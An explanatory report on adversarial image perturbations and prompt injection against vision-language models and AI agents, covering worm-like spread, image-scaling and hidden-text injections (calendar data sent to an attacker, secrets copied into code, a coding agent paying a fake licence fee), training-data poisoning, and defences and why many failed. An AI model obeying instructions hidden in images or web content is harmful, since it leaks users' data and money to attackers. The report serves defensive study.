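Some images with smaller perturbations kept spreading from album to album even though the agents stopped writing the harmful sentence. A separate encoder chose the images, so an agent could keep passing on an image that no longer affected what it wrote. The same could happen with memes on a social network, where people share a picture because it is funny, regardless of its effect on anyone's agent.

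### The comparison with a computer worm

Aichberger and colleagues compare the attack to a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another without anyone having to open it. They do so because a hijacked agent could like or share the post that hijacked it, so that other people's agents would see it too. They call this possibility the first demonstration of a worm for such agents, to the best of their knowledge. But neither of their two programs posted anything, and they left the study of spreading to future work.

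A worm exploits a flaw in one piece of software, so it spreads widely only if many machines run that software. A perturbed picture similarly needs many agents to run the same model in the same way. But software companies sell identical copies of a program to millions of people, whereas agents use models from several competing companies, and developers often adapt the public ones.

Whether the picture would spread by itself depends on how many other agents each hijacked agent hijacks, and so partly on how popular the targeted model is. To use invented audience figures, suppose a hijacked agent's repost appears in 1,000 people's feeds, 50 of those people have agents that read it, and 2% of those agents run the targeted model, so that one susceptible agent sees the picture. If the attack works 67% of the time, as the memory program did on new screens after the agent had found its own way to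 the site, each hijacked agent hijacks about 0.7 others on average, and the spread dies out. If 10% of the agents run the targeted model, each hijacks about 3.4 others, and the spread accelerates.

The calculation also assumes that every hijacked agent can post and does so without asking its user. Many agents have no access to a social media account or need their user's approval before they post.

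People could remove this obstacle by sharing the picture themselves. The attack would then spread like any popular meme and affect whichever agents ran the targeted model. That is closer to an infected attachment that people forward to each other than to a worm. Its reach would depend on the joke's appeal as well as on the perturbation.

Users can usually stop a worm from spreading by installing a corrected version of the software, but a new version of a model may not stop a perturbation. Han and colleagues found that pictures made for one version of Microsoft's Phi-3 Vision still worked 88% of the time on its successor.

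### Instructions that a model can read

Images can also contain written instructions that people overlook but a model reads and follows, which is a form of prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need to tailor the image to a particular model's weights, so the same instructions may work on models from different companies.

In *Agent Smith*, a picture containing written instructions infected no agents. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech had similar trouble with faint text, because their three models could not reliably read even black words on a white background. Both groups used early open models. Current models read text in pictures far better, which makes them more useful but also exposes them to this kind of attack.

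In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated a version in which the words are not readable in the original file. Many services shrink a large picture before they pass it to the model. Shrinking combines many pixels into one, and an attacker can arrange the original pixels so that the user sees a harmless picture and instructions appear only in the smaller version the model receives.

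The company's researchers used this method on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. When a user uploaded the picture, the assistant sent information from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. It didn't ask the user first, because the default settings of a connected service approved every action in advance. The method also worked on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's agent.

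Whether a picture of this kind works depends on how the service shrinks images, not on the model's weights. Several methods are common, and software packages implement them differently, so Trail of Bits had to work out which one each product used. One file might therefore work on two unrelated models that use the same resizing software, but fail on one of those models in a service that resizes images differently. Social networks make the attack harder, since a platform that shrinks the upload itself could destroy the hidden text or reveal it to everyone who sees the post.

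In July 2026, researchers at the University of Missouri–Kansas City demonstrated Ghostcommit, an attack on AI coding agents. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes how they put written instructions in an image inside a software project, along with a text file that directed agents to the image. The agent followed the instructions later, during a different task. According to Hyrax's *Ghostcommit* (2026), the agent copied the project's passwords and other secrets, in disguised form, into new code.

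NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* attributes the attack's success to a gap in how developers review changes to AI-assisted projects, rather than to a specific software flaw. The attack needed the text file to direct the agent to the image. A meme in a feed would have no such file, so the attack would work only if the agent treated words in a stranger's picture as instructions from its user.

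## Has anyone spread perturbed images at scale, and what holds attackers back?

There appears to be no public record of anyone spreading perturbed memes and making deployed recognition systems fail. Attackers use crude edits to get pictures past filters, and the traps they set for AI agents are mostly text. Artists have come closest to spreading perturbed images in large numbers, with the aim of disrupting the training of image generators.

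### Four million pictures from two social networks

*Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) reports the most direct search for such images. In 2018 the researchers collected about 4 million pictures from the Chinese forum site Baidu Tieba and the Chinese microblogging site Sina Weibo. Among them they found 4,353 pornographic advertisements that spammers had altered to get past automatic filters.

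The alterations, such as added noise or covered parts of the picture, were easy to see. Spammers had no reason to hide them, since a customer only had to recognise what was on offer.

These edits made commercial systems miss many of the same pictures. Yuan and colleagues ran the pictures through detectors from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, each of which caught between 28% and 40% of them. All four detectors missed 35.6% of the pictures, compared with the roughly 19% expected if their misses had been independent. The researchers counted only pictures that at least one detector had missed, but this should make the misses look less connected, so it cannot explain the excess.

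Yuan and colleagues also looked for pictures that seemed almost unaltered but got past every detector, which would have suggested a calculated perturbation. They found none. To test their search tool, they made 200 adversarial images that fooled Yahoo's detector, and the tool flagged 196.

This is good evidence about how those spammers worked in 2018. But the tool searched only for sexual pictures that carried text or a QR code, so it would have missed a perturbed cat meme that set off false alarms.

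### What working attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples. They also studied data from a security company's detector of phishing sites, which are fake pages that steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined a few of the rest and found tricks that attackers had used for decades.

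Apruzzese and colleagues argue from such cases that attackers prefer simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given adversarial attacks a low priority. Their title is stronger than their conclusion, though. On a poster about the work, they acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)".

Proof of an attack would be hard to get, because when a perturbed picture fools a filter, the result looks like any other mistake by the filter. Nobody has a reason to report it unless they suspect an attack and have the original picture for comparison. A database with no recorded attacks is therefore better evidence against a large, disruptive attack than against small ones.

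Some later statements repeat earlier work instead of drawing on a new search. For example, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says there is no concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to get past a network intrusion detector, but takes this claim from earlier work by Apruzzese and others.

Apruzzese and colleagues also point out that a model is usually one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam filter has four layers. The upper layers block most bulk attacks, often without machine learning, and few posts reach the deep learning model at the bottom. A spammer has to get past every layer. Causing a false alarm may be easier, because a single layer might be enough to block a post. That depends on how the system combines the layers' results, which outsiders seldom know.

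### Hidden text on live websites

Attackers have already used written instructions on live websites to target AI agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In both, the attackers pushed their sites up the search rankings and put instructions where agents would read them but people would not see them.

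One site posed as the documentation for a programming library. It contained instructions for coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, which was worthless, and sending the money to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler tested an agent on the site with 26 language models, and the agent paid when it used four of them. The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency. Two models classified it as genuine, but only when they did not have the real site to compare it with.

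The plain-text attack worked on only four of 26 models, but those four included versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini, and the attackers had not tailored the text to any model's weights. The perturbed wallpaper that hijacked three Llama models failed on a fourth from the same series. Plain text is the better choice for an attacker who does not know which agents will visit.

Even this easy method seems rare where researchers have looked. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, reports that the security company Signals Corps scanned the headers of 217 million web responses. Headers are lines of data that a site sends with a page and that visitors normally never see. The company found text for AI agents in the headers of 7,959 sites, 30 of which were trying to inject instructions. It also read llms.txt files, which offer guidance to AI models, on 113,457 sites and found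 two injection attempts. The scans did not cover the text of the pages, where part of Zscaler's campaigns took place, so the true number of attempts is probably higher.

### Millions of downloads by artists

The closest case to a mass release of perturbed pictures comes from Glaze and Nightshade, two free programs for artists from Ben Zhao's laboratory at the University of Chicago. Glaze makes a picture look to an image generator as if it were in a different style, so someone who trains their own copy of a generator on an artist's work should get a poor imitation. Nightshade changes what the picture seems to contain and is meant to damage the generator for everyone who uses it.

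Both programs spread quickly. Nightshade had 250,000 downloads within five days, by the end of January 2024, according to the University of Chicago's *AI poisoning tool Nightshade received 250,000 downloads in 5 days* (2024). University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* reports almost seven million downloads of Glaze, and Research in Germany's *Light in the darkness* (2025) reports more than 8.8 million for the two programs combined. These figures count downloads of the software. Some people never used it, and others may have treated hundreds of pictures, so the number of perturbed pictures online could be far above or below 8.8 million.

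*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes how the second program works. To poison the word "dog", the program takes a captioned photograph of a dog and a generated picture of, say, a cat. It then looks for a small change to the photograph that makes an image generator compute internal features for it close to those of the cat. The caption still says "dog". A generator that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when people ask for dogs.

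In tests on four image generators, only 50 poisoned pictures were enough to corrupt 70% to 80% of the output for a word, and 200 corrupted more than 84%. Poisoning one word also affected related words, so poisoning "fantasy art" affected "dragon". Poisoning 250 words in one generator left it unable to produce meaningful pictures of anything.

This is because even a huge training collection contains relatively few pictures of any one thing. In a popular collection of 600 million, only about 0.1% have captions that mention dogs. For a generator they trained from scratch, the researchers needed about 2% as many poisoned pictures as clean ones on the same subject. If that ratio held for dogs in the larger collection, artists would need at least 12,000 poisoned dog pictures, ideally all pushing towards the same wrong animal.

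Shan and colleagues trained or updated all of these generators themselves, using at most a million ordinary pictures for each. Their results do not show that artists' posts have damaged a commercial generator.

### Why a poisoned picture is a poor test of recognisers

An adversarial meme causes an already trained model to make an error on that one picture. A Nightshade picture has no effect until a developer trains an image generator on it along with many others. The training changes the generator's weights, which causes errors in new pictures it makes for people who have never seen the poisoned ones.

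Nightshade uses a similar calculation to attacks on assistants, moving a picture's features towards those of something else. But a Nightshade picture works only if recognisers still identify it correctly. Developers often use an automatic check to discard training pictures that do not match their captions. If the check mistook the perturbed dog for a cat, it would discard the picture for not matching the caption "dog". Shan and colleagues therefore designed the pictures to match their captions under both automatic and human inspection.

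This fits what Zhao told an audience in Chicago. Asked whether Nightshade could interfere with older AI tools such as classifiers, he said it could not, according to University of Chicago Magazine. The magazine mentions no test results, and a perturbation made for one purpose might occasionally cause errors in another kind of model. Still, if Zhao is right, the lack of reports of widespread misread artwork doesn't show that recognisers could withstand an attack designed to fool them.

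Millions of people downloaded software that perturbs pictures because they objected to how companies were using their work. They didn't expect to make money from it, and they didn't need to understand the mathematics. A program that aimed its perturbations at moderation filters could find volunteers in the same way.

### LightShed and the weakness of public tools

Defenders can also study a public tool. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) ran protection programs on their own pictures to get examples with known perturbations. They used these examples to train a network that finds and removes the perturbations in new pictures.

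*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains the method. The network learns to ignore what a picture shows and to reconstruct only the added pattern, which tends to be more regular than the picture itself. If the reconstruction contains more information than a set threshold, LightShed treats the picture as protected and subtracts the pattern:

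cleaned picture = x′ − δ̂,

where x′ is the protected picture and δ̂ is the network's estimate of the perturbation.

LightShed detected 99.98% of the Nightshade pictures in the tests and flagged no unprotected ones. It also worked on Glaze, and one trained network could recognise several kinds of protection. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists who use such tools still risk having companies train on their work without consent.

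Other methods do not need matched examples. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026) uses general image models to remove the protection from pictures. An older method adds random noise to a picture and then redraws it with an AI upscaler. The Glaze team responded that the older method's effect varied considerably between styles and artists, and that Glaze 2.1 offered stronger protection. However, artists cannot update pictures that someone has already copied, so each new removal method threatens the protected pictures posted before it.

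Anyone planning a mass attack on recognisers would face the same trade-off. Releasing a tool would bring in helpers, but it would also let platforms generate as many training examples as they wanted. Keeping the tool private would prevent this, but the attacker would then have to make and post the pictures alone.

### A million views and a handful of readings

If a perturbed meme becomes popular, the number of people who see it is a poor guide to how many machines process it. When someone presses a share button, the platform can show its stored copy without checking it again. A new upload gives the filter another chance to check the image, but the platform may recognise the file and reuse its earlier result.

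Suppose, for illustration, that a meme gets a million views on one platform from 2,000 uploads of 50 different versions. A filter that checks every upload runs 2,000 times, while one that reuses its verdict on each version runs 50 times. If one viewer in 10,000 asks an assistant about the meme, assistants process it 100 times.

A classifier normally gives the same file the same score every time, so 2,000 readings are not 2,000 independent chances to fool the filter. If the first copy fails, identical copies will normally fail too. Assistants vary more, because they can give different answers to the same question.

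Reusing verdicts can spread an error further than the perturbation could. Suppose the filter wrongly labels a perturbed cat meme as violent and the platform stores that verdict with the picture's perceptual hash. The platform may then block every similar image, including the clean original and copies in which compression has destroyed the perturbation. If it shares its list with other companies, their services could also block the meme, even though their own classifiers would have labeled it correctly.

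The same mechanism can end the error, because once a reviewer sees that the picture shows a cat and corrects the stored verdict, the correction can apply to every copy at once. A platform that had already approved the original might also pass the perturbed copy without running the classifier. But platforms have reason to be more careful about reusing a "harmless" verdict, since a new caption can make an innocent picture hateful.

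Yuan and colleagues found one advertisement that spammers had posted 4,171 times, using 251 accounts, in 298 threads across 48 forums. If the site had matched new posts against a copy it had already correctly judged, it could have blocked most of them. They do not report how long each copy stayed online.

If a platform wrongly removes a meme that thousands of people have posted, many of them will complain, and anyone who looks at the meme will see that the filter was wrong. Meta restored the No Kings account after about 90 minutes. A user who loses an account over an obscure picture may wait much longer, so a false alarm could harm that user more.

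A popular meme is also easier to investigate, and the attacker cannot withdraw it once it has spread. If it uses a familiar template, a researcher can line up a clean copy and subtract it, leaving the perturbation plus any damage from compression.

Spreading an image across many platforms can also weaken the perturbation. Sharing within one platform keeps the file intact but leads to few new readings by recognition systems. Screenshots, new captions and uploads to other services lead to more readings but change the pixels. Nothing in this process favours the copies that still fool machines, so if a fifth of the working copies lost their effect in each round of copying, only about 11% would still work after ten rounds.

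### One success in a million

Aichberger and colleagues argue that one success in a million would be enough to compromise hundreds of computers. They acknowledge that this requires an agent to come across the picture and to be running a model that the attacker prepared for.

Some invented numbers show what the argument requires. Take 300 million people with agents, and suppose that:

- one in 1,000 of them comes across the meme, which makes 300,000 people;
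- for 5% of those people, the agent reads the picture, which makes 15,000 agents;
- 2% of those agents run the targeted model, which leaves 300.

If the attack always works on that model, it hijacks 300 computers, or one for every million users. So the figure is possible, but only if the meme is fairly popular. If only 3,000 of these people came across it, the expected number of victims would be three.

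The average can also be misleading because agents of the same brand usually share a model. If all 15,000 agents came from one company that had a 2% chance of using the targeted model, the average would still be 300, but the attacker would have a 98% chance of hijacking none.

An attacker can improve the odds by targeting a model that many agents are known to use or by posting many pictures. An attacker can also buy advertisements aimed at people likely to have agents, as Aichberger and colleagues suggest, but those payments usually leave records that investigators can follow.

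A few hundred hijacked computers could be well worth a criminal's effort, but they would not amount to a mass failure of recognition systems. They would all be running the same model, and every other system could read the picture correctly.

### Cheaper ways to get the same result

Making a perturbation does not take much computation. Nightshade needed an average of 94 seconds per picture on a single graphics card. A picture that has to work in more situations takes more computation. Aichberger and colleagues needed at most 3,000 calculation steps for a picture that worked on one request and one screen, up to 28,000 for one that worked on new requests and screens, and about 74,000 for one that worked on three models.

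Attackers may spend more on people's time than on computing. The poster by Apruzzese and colleagues quotes the view that the expensive part is building a tool that can produce varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature. They also looked at a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible. The winners needed 320 attempts but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on what they knew about phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the time people spent.

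Attackers on social media also get little feedback. A platform may act hours after an image is posted or combine several signals, so an attacker whose post disappears cannot tell whether the perturbation was responsible, and one who hopes that strangers' posts will disappear knows even less.

Most attackers have simpler options. Someone who wants to mislead the public can put a false caption on a real photograph, which works without fooling any model. Spammers can use visible edits, since *Old Tricks, New Models* found that simple changes still defeated commercial image moderation in 2026. Someone who wants to control an agent can try written instructions, which are easy to change if they fail.

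A perturbation has an advantage when the attacker wants a machine to misread a picture that must look innocent to the people sharing it. A false caption can persuade readers that a photograph is fake, but they may check with an AI assistant, and a perturbation could make the assistant call it fake too. A perturbation could also make a cat picture trigger a violence filter without the visible text that would put people off sharing it. These goals suit harassment, propaganda or protest better than fraud, and an attacker with such motives may not care whether the attack pays for itself.

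Apruzzese and colleagues gathered their evidence before millions of people were asking assistants about pictures, and much of it concerns criminals trying to get past a detector, so it is weaker evidence about someone who wants to discredit an assistant or silence a political group. The argument that attacks take too much effort would also weaken if one skilled person released an easy-to-use program, as Zhao's laboratory did for artists, because each later user would need only a picture and a few minutes.

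## Which defences reduce the risk?

No available defence stops every adversarial image. Some make a model harder to fool but reduce its accuracy on ordinary images or require more computing time. Others limit the harm caused by a model's mistakes without changing the model. A mass attack has to fool many systems with one image that stays in public view, which gives defenders options they lack against an image made for a single target.

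### Training on perturbed images

In ordinary training, engineers adjust a model's weights to reduce its error on a batch of pictures. In adversarial training, they first perturb each picture against the model in its current state, then adjust the weights to reduce the error on the perturbed versions. They repeat both steps with every batch. Write θ for the weights, y for the correct label and L for the error. The engineers look for the θ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

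average over all training pictures of [ the largest L(θ, x + δ, y) with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

The part in brackets is the attacker's calculation, so every training step contains a small attack. This makes training much slower.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The adversarially trained models came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack. For each test, the table shows the most robust model and the most accurate ordinary model. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

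| Test and budget | Most robust model, no attack | Same model, under attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

These are large gains, because an undefended classifier usually gets almost nothing right under such attacks. Still, even with its changes to each picture limited to half the usual size, the attack made the best ImageNet model fail on about a fifth of the pictures it would otherwise have labelled correctly. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

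The best ordinary models also have better designs or more training data, which explains part of their lead. Compared with ordinary models of the same design, the 30 robust ImageNet models were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. Bunzel complains that research papers rarely report this gap, although a company might accept a loss of 2 points and reject a loss of 10. On a platform that checks 10 million pictures a day, each point lost means 100,000 more mistakes a day, nearly all of them on pictures that nobody has attacked. A filter with two possible answers might lose less accuracy than a classifier with 1,000 labels.

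These tests give the attacker the model's weights, so they probably exaggerate the danger from a meme made using a surrogate model. But adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training, and Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich add that it scales poorly to larger models.

### Hardened vision encoders

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* that training a whole vision-language model this way from the start would take too much data and computing. They instead harden only the vision encoder and put it back into the otherwise unchanged model. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who compared more than 100 attacks.)

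One defence trains a copy of CLIP's encoder on perturbed pictures so that each picture's embedding stays close to the original encoder's embedding of the clean version, and closer to its own caption than to other captions. In one example, researchers asked LLaVA which ride a perturbed picture showed. With the standard encoder it answered "None", with an older hardened encoder "Bus", and with the new one "Ferris wheel", the correct answer. The perturbation limit was only 2/255, a quarter of the usual one.

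Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that this approach limits how robust a model can become, because the new encoder has to stay compatible with the old one. They instead used an encoder trained on perturbed pictures and captions on a very large scale, and trained LLaVA to work with it. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of questions about pictures when the attacker had full access to the model and perturbations were limited to 8/255.

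| Version of LLaVA | No attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP encoder | 54.5% | 0% |
| Hardened CLIP encoder, swapped in | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Encoder trained on perturbed pictures at large scale | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Same encoder, plus adversarial training of the other parts | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The best version of the encoder kept about three-fifths of its accuracy under attack, while the standard encoder kept none. Adversarial training of the model's other parts helped only when the encoder was already robust. With the standard encoder, it reduced accuracy on clean pictures to 36.5% and left accuracy under attack at zero.

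The defence seems to work better against targeted attacks, which a mass false alarm would require. When Malik and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce a chosen caption, they succeeded almost every time with the standard encoder and far less often with their robust versions of it. They tested only 25 pictures, with three target captions for each.

Hardened encoders often do worse than ordinary ones on unusual but innocent pictures, and a platform receives many more of these than adversarial images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested vision-language models on natural variations that tend to confuse them, and found that robust versions of CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases.

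Hardening also does not make systems more varied. Most large vision-language models rely on CLIP as their image encoder, according to *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026). If their developers all switched to the same hardened version, each model would fail less often, but many of the remaining failures would occur on the same images.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing has a mathematical guarantee. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them and reports the most common label. A small perturbation cannot change the vote much, because the original and the perturbed picture produce nearly the same collection of noisy copies.

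Write σ for the typical size of the noise and p for the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. If p is above one half, no perturbation with a total size below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. The total size is the square root of the sum of all the squared pixel changes, so this guarantee measures perturbations differently from the usual budget.

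Suppose σ is 0.25 on a scale where full brightness is 1. This is heavy noise, about 64 steps out of 255. If 99% of noisy copies get the label "cat", Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and R is about 0.58. On a 224 × 224 colour image, a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has a total size of about 12.2, or 21 times R. Even changing every value by one step gives a total size of 1.5, which is still outside the guarantee. More noise would extend the guarantee but also obscure the picture. The classifier may well resist some perturbations larger than R, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

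The method also has to run the model many times on each picture to estimate p, so a platform that used 100 noisy copies would need 100 times as much computing.

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, average the embeddings of the noisy copies instead of counting labels. Their guarantee concerns the cosine between the averaged embedding of the perturbed picture and the embedding of the original. It stays at 0.5 or above as long as the total size of the perturbation does not exceed

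R = σ × (Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹(0.75)).

To find S, Xia and colleagues average the cosine between noisy and clean embeddings of the picture, add 1 and divide by 2. If that average is 0.9 and σ is again 0.25, S is 0.95 and R is about 0.24. They also add small components before and after the encoder to make its embeddings steadier under noise without retraining it.

Several services that share an encoder could use such a guarantee for different tasks. It covers tasks that compare embeddings, such as matching a picture with a label, but not the sentences an assistant writes. Jain and colleagues note that guarantees for the whole process, from picture to written answer, remain difficult to provide.

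### Cleaning and checking the input

Another option, which takes less computing, is to alter each picture before the model processes it. Platforms already do this unintentionally when they compress uploads. Jain and colleagues describe feature squeezing, in which a system reduces the number of brightness levels or smooths the picture, then compares the model's outputs for the original and altered versions. A big difference suggests a perturbation. The method needs no retraining, but it usually gives only partial protection against an attacker who expects it.

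One reason is that rounding largely preserves the average change, as it does in JPEG compression. Suppose a system keeps only 8 brightness levels, 32 steps apart, and an attacker raises a pixel value by 8. Three times out of four the change disappears, but one time in four the value jumps by 32, so the average rise over a detailed picture is still 8.

Adding random noise to each picture worked better in tests by Malik and colleagues. It raised the accuracy of LLaVA with the standard encoder from near zero to about the level of the robust versions, with little loss on clean pictures. The noise moved a perturbed picture's embedding back towards the original's, raising the average cosine similarity between the two from 0.53 to 0.71. The defence still worked when the attacker expected noise and averaged the attack calculation over noisy copies, but it failed against an attacker with full access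 who could adapt to the whole defence. Adding a written warning to the model that a picture might be perturbed hardly helped.

A service with a narrow purpose can also reject any picture that doesn't fit it. For example, an app for depositing cheques can reject pictures of anything else. Social networks and general assistants cannot use this defence because they accept almost any picture.

### Why so many defences have failed

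Zhang and colleagues recount a long series of failed defences. In 2017, two researchers got past all ten detection methods they examined. In 2018, another team broke seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference. In 2020, a third team broke all thirteen of the newer defences it studied.

These defences had seemed to work when their inventors tested them. Some inventors had tried only existing attacks, while others, including those behind the thirteen defences, had tried to tailor an attack to their own defence but had missed the ones that worked. A detector trained on old adversarial images learns to recognise the traces those attacks leave. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for an image that fools both it and the recognition system. The budget allows so many possible images that some will often fool both.

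A defence can also make a model look safer in tests than it is. Some defences, such as coarse rounding, make the model's error barely change or change erratically when the image is altered slightly, so a standard attack can't work out which alterations would fool the model. Images that fool it still exist, and a determined attacker can find them by other means. Researchers call this effect obfuscated gradients, and it accounted for all seven failures in the second study.

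For this reason, researchers now prefer adaptive evaluation, in which the tester designs the attack with full knowledge of the defence. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested eight defences against hidden instructions, using ordinary and adaptive versions of three attacks. In 16 of the 24 combinations, the adaptive version did at least as well as the ordinary one. In the other eight it did worse, but the researchers suspect that some defences only gave the attack's search poor guidance and would still fail in the worst case.

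*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks easily got past one defence but that another remained robust. The robust defence used a complex separate model, which made the attacker's calculation harder. The study tested visible patches instead of faint perturbations.

Adaptive tests of defences for web-browsing agents are still limited, according to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026). In the paper's own tests, the attacker knows how a defence works but not its weights, and has up to ten rounds to refine a deceptive pop-up. It starts afresh for each defence and each web page.

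Someone who releases a single meme cannot tailor it to each defence, because the same file has to get past all of them. A simple defence that would fail against an attack designed to beat it may therefore still reduce the damage from a mass attack, provided that different services use different defences and keep the details private.

Adapting an attack to a particular defence used to require an expert. In early 2025, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues) tested whether AI agents could do it. The paper's agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of defences from real research code, and a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. AI models have improved greatly since then, so defenders should not rely on attackers lacking expertise.

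### The attacker who tests in private

Zhang and colleagues doubt that better models will solve the problem soon, since basic attack techniques from ten years ago still work. They consider even a defence that stopped 95% of attempts insufficient, because an attacker could make many variants, test them through a company's paid interface or a private social media account, and publish only one that works.

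If each variant has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 variants has a 64% chance of finding at least one that works. With 60 variants, the chance is 95%.

Fooling several services with the same file is much harder. If five services each stop 95% of variants and their errors are independent, only one variant in 3.2 million fools all five. At 94 seconds per picture, the time Nightshade needed, one graphics card would take more than nine years to make that many. But if all five services use the same encoder and fail on the same variants, one variant in 20 still fools them all. The pessimistic argument is therefore strongest for attacks on one assistant, or on many services that are nearly identical.

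Zhang and colleagues say that companies can make their systems safer without fixing the underlying weakness. They suggest that assistants explain their reasoning, because a longer answer may reveal that the model has mistaken one thing for another. An attacker who writes the question can hide this clue by asking for a single sentence, but cannot control how thousands of strangers phrase their own questions. They also suggest that platforms limit how widely an assistant's answers spread, label them as possibly misleading, and issue retractions when answers turn out to be false.

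They reported their findings in February 2026 to xAI, which makes Grok, and offered to wait two months before publishing. They received no reply.

### Safeguards that gain from scale

Varied models defend mainly against mass attacks. If every company used a different encoder, each one would be as easy to fool as before, but making them all fail on the same meme would be much harder.

A single platform can also use different models together, removing a picture only if two unrelated models both flag it. If a perturbed cat picture triggers each model 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both flag it only 4% of the time. However, the platform also misses more real violations. If each model catches 90% of them, both catch only 81%. The platform can avoid most of this loss by sending pictures the models disagree on to a person, but it then has to pay more reviewers.

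Rechecking widely shared pictures suits a mass attack because the attack picture gets rechecked once it spreads. Suppose a platform receives 10 million pictures a day and rechecks the 1,000 most common. Human reviewers spending a minute on each would need about 17 hours in total. Randomised smoothing with 100 copies of each picture would add only 1% to the platform's computing, although running it on every upload would take far too much. Neither check would cover a picture sent to one victim, because it wouldn't be shared widely enough.

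The second check has to use people or a different model, since the same classifier would normally repeat its mistake. The platform must also count blocked uploads. Otherwise, a meme that triggers false alarms would never appear popular, because the filter would remove each copy before anyone could share it.

Removing known copies works well when someone has perturbed a harmful picture so that filters accept it. Once a reviewer recognises one copy, the platform can use that copy's perceptual hash to find the others. If a harmless meme sets off false alarms, removing copies would help the attacker, because it would probably delete the clean original too. The platform should instead record that the picture is harmless and use that record to override the classifier. An assistant could use a similar record to look up the correct description of a picture that has fooled it before.

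Appealing to a human reviewer works against any perturbation that people cannot see, because the reviewer still sees what the image shows. Appeals work better against a mass attack than a single one, because the first correct decision can settle every case if the platform groups appeals by image. The platform needs enough reviewers to handle a sudden rush of appeals. An automated appeal that relies on the original model will probably repeat the error.

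### Signed photographs and confirmed actions

A signed provenance record shows where a picture came from. When a camera takes a photograph, it can calculate a short code from the pixel values and sign it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the file, and the check fails if even one pixel value has changed. Zhang and colleagues describe such checks, which tie an image to the device that captured it, as a hypothetical solution to doubts about authenticity.

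Ordinary resizing and compression would also break a simple signature, so researchers have designed cryptographic proofs that a picture was made from a signed original using only permitted edits. But a photograph of a screen showing a perturbed picture would carry a genuine signature. In simulated tests by Nasery and colleagues, perturbations mostly survived being photographed from a screen.

Signatures suit news photographs better than memes. An assistant could check the signature on a photograph of a real event instead of judging its authenticity from the pixels. Most memes have been shared by many people and have no signed original, so a missing signature is almost no help in telling whether someone has perturbed them.

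The simplest safeguard for agents is to ask the user before doing anything costly or hard to undo. The request should display the original picture and the seller's own text, because a summary by the agent's model would repeat the model's mistake. A user asked to approve buying the supposed Rolex would then see a cheap watch. The user can also refuse if the agent proposes to run a program they never asked for.

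Confirmation protects each user separately, so it is as useful against one attack as against many. If agents need approval to post, a hijacked agent cannot spread the picture to other agents on its own. But people who see too many requests start approving them without reading, so developers have to reserve confirmation for a few kinds of action, such as spending money, running code and publishing under the user's name.
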